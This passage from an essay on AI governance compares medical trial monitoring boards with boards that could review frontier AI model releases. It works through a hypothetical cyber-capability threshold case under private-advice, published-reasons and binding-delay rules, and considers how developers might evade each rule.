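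The practice of giving written reasons for overriding a recommendation would carry over unchanged, although medicine seldom requires it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, how and when, and why they reject the rest. Yoshino and Lemos would require a public response to every recommendation. For a model release, developers need to publish their reasons before launch, while customers and officials can still react. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes release gates and override controls among the things a company's own auditors could check, so they could confirm that managers had published their reasons before launch.

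| Feature | What it does in medicine | What an AI developer would need | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter agreed in advance | Stops people bending the rules to fit the results | A definition of "release" and a duty to consult | Almost as it is |
| Thresholds set in advance | Limits false alarms and excuses for delay | Outside help in setting them, and a report of every test | With changes |
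| Results hidden from the company | Protects the trial from bias | Not possible, though the board can hide the test | Not at all |
| Access independent of the product team | Gives the board figures the sponsor has not shaped | A direct route from the testers, and full-time assessors | With changes |
| Closed sessions | Keeps interim results secret | Narrow categories of secret, each with an end date | With changes |
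| Conflict screening | Excludes or discloses financial ties | An outside screener and a waiting period | With changes |
| Indemnity | Lets members give unwelcome advice | The same promise, plus a safe harbor for testers | With changes |
| Public hearing on a redacted record | Exposes the evidence to questions | An independent analysis, a referee for redactions and more time | With large changes |
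| Recorded vote | Makes disagreement visible | A fixed question and a published count | As it is |
| Written reasons for an override | Makes the decider answer the advice | Publication before launch | As it is |
| Protection from removal | Stops officials replacing critics | Fixed terms, advance funding and enforceable rights | With changes |

### A hypothetical release under three rules

In a hypothetical release, a developer plans to offer a new model to the public in 30 days and sends the final test results to a seven-member board. Under the board's charter, a model exceeds the cyberattack threshold if it takes over 11 or more of 50 test networks. This model took over 13, and it exceeded no other threshold.

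The board votes 5–2 for a limited release. For 60 days, only vetted organizations that defend computer systems would get the model, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tool. The developer would then add safeguards and repeat the test.

The company disagrees. Its engineers argue that four of the 13 networks the model beat had an old flaw that most real businesses fixed long ago. Excluding those four leaves 9 successes out of 46, or 19.6 percent, just under the 20 percent limit. The engineers may be right about the flaw, but they noticed it only after seeing which networks the model had beaten, and nobody has checked whether other networks were unrealistically hard. In a drug trial, blinded specialists would settle such a dispute. Under the strictest of the three threshold rules, excluding the four networks would not have changed the result, because 9 out of 46 is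 far too high to rule out a true rate of 20 percent.

If the board's advice is private, the chief executive can read its recommendation, ignore it, and launch on the planned date. The advice still has some effect, since management can no longer say that nobody warned it, and the two sides may have agreed on some extra safeguards. But customers see only the launch announcement, and confidentiality agreements prevent board members from correcting it.

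Sending the recommendation to the directors as well would help if they were willing to act. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the directors or another oversight body, and finally to a government agency if nobody has dealt with them. They concede that the last step will be hard to agree on while assessments are voluntary.

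A rule requiring published reasons would still let the company launch the model, but at least five working days beforehand it would have to publish the vote, the threshold, the result and its argument about the four networks. Security experts could then judge whether the flaw is rare, business customers could delay using the model or strengthen their defenses, and legislators could see what the company decided. Knowing that these groups will read the reasons, the chief executive might offer a compromise, such as giving defenders two weeks of early access.

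The company could get around this rule with an empty explanation, such as a statement that it had "carefully considered the board's views". It could also redact the figures as commercially sensitive, or privately lobby members until they softened the recommendation, so that there was no override to report. To prevent this, the board should write its own summary, and the charter should list the facts that the company may not remove. Publication also has a drawback, because attackers learn which model is worth trying.

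OpenAI proposed something similar for federal law in June 2026. Its blueprint would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluators could recommend safeguards but not block the model, and the developer would disclose the findings and its response. Khan, who analyzes the blueprint line by line, thinks this could work for most of the framework but is weakest against catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo. The blueprint would also let a developer release a model if the government missed its deadline. In the hypothetical case, a company could exploit such a clause by sending the board 10,000 pages of results on the last permitted day. Khan proposes a short extension instead when the evaluators run late.

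Under a binding delay rule, the five votes postpone the public launch for up to 60 days, and the company may give the model only to the vetted defenders until the launch. This is the only rule that guarantees the defenders their head start. Everyone else loses up to two months of access, and two months is 13 to 20 percent of the time a model typically stays current. A competitor with no board may also release a similar model in the meantime.

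A company could get around the delay by calling the launch a "preview" for two million selected customers, or by describing the new model as a minor update to an old one. It could use the model internally, where it might do harm without any release. It could also wait out the 60 days, change nothing and launch. Homewood and colleagues add that, in a voluntary delay, the company may decide which findings it accepts and has an incentive to make quick, inadequate fixes to proceed. They suggest that the company define, before a review, which actions it will postpone and which failures will trigger the postponement. The board, or its assessors, should also decide whether the repeat test is good enough.

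| Rule | What happens on the planned date | Who learns of the disagreement | Easiest way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Public launch | Management, perhaps the directors | Ignore the advice |
| Published reasons | Public launch, unless pressure changes the plan | Everyone | Give vague reasons or redact the figures |
| Binding delay | Limited release to defenders | Everyone, if the charter requires publication | Relabel the release or wait out the delay |

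Some proposals go beyond a delay. According to Khan, eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a single national project to build very advanced AI, proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject the training of new models. The more power a board has, the more a company or government gains by controlling who sits on it, so members of a board whose decisions are binding need the strongest protection against removal.

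If the company could still withdraw a model after release, publishing the reasons for the release decision is probably the best starting point, because it adds little burden. A binding delay would be worth the greater burden if the company planned to publish the model's weights.

### A private board followed by a public committee

A release like the hypothetical one could use both of medicine's panels. The private board would review the evidence before launch, when it contains dangerous details and time is short. A public committee would meet during the limited release, when defenders have begun to fix the flaws and less of the evidence needs to stay secret.

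In the example, the company would begin the limited release on the original launch date. About 30 days later, it would publish a redacted record containing the 13 successes, the dispute over the four networks, the board's vote and a description of the new safeguards. The embedded assessors would publish their own analysis alongside it. The committee would hold its hearing around day 45, giving outsiders two weeks to read the documents instead of the two days the FDA allows.

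By then the assessors would have repeated the test on 50 new networks. If the model succeeded on only three of them, it would pass even the strictest threshold rule, and the committee could use the hearing to focus on whether the test resembled real attacks. The committee would vote on general release, and the company would publish its decision and reasons by day 60.

Most models would not need a hearing, because the private board would find no threshold exceeded or the company would accept its advice. The committee could instead meet once a year to examine the board's record and the thresholds. How much risk the public should bear is partly a question of values, and people outside the industry have as good a claim to answer it as security experts. The annual meeting would also let Newman and colleagues' wider group of participants have a say in the thresholds without giving hundreds of people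 access to secrets.

The same people should not sit on both the private board and the public committee. A board member who also sat on the committee might reveal confidential information in public, and would be defending an earlier vote instead of looking at the evidence afresh. One board member could present the board's reasoning to the committee and answer questions, then leave the discussion to others.

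No one should change a threshold while judging a model against it. The committee could conclude from the hearing that the 20 percent limit was too strict, but any new limit should apply only to later models. Otherwise every company that exceeded a threshold would have a reason to argue for a higher one.

It is also unwise for a board to advise on the safeguards it assesses. An assessor who has spent a month helping engineers repair a monitoring system will find it hard to report that the repair failed. The board can describe the weakness and leave the company to design the fix.

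Compliance reviews should also stay separate from reviews of the safety framework itself, a distinction Homewood and colleagues make. An accounting firm could do much of the compliance work. If one report covered both, a company with a weak framework could advertise its clean compliance result as evidence that its model was safe.

Finally, the developer should not appoint both panels. It can reasonably help choose the private board, whose members will see its secrets, provided that someone else screens them. The public committee needs the trust of people who do not trust the company, so the company should not appoint it. Until a government agency takes on the job, several developers could pay in advance into an independent fund that appoints the committee and hires its staff. The committee could then hear cases from all of them, and would notice if one company reported 20 percent for a result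 that another would report as 40 percent.
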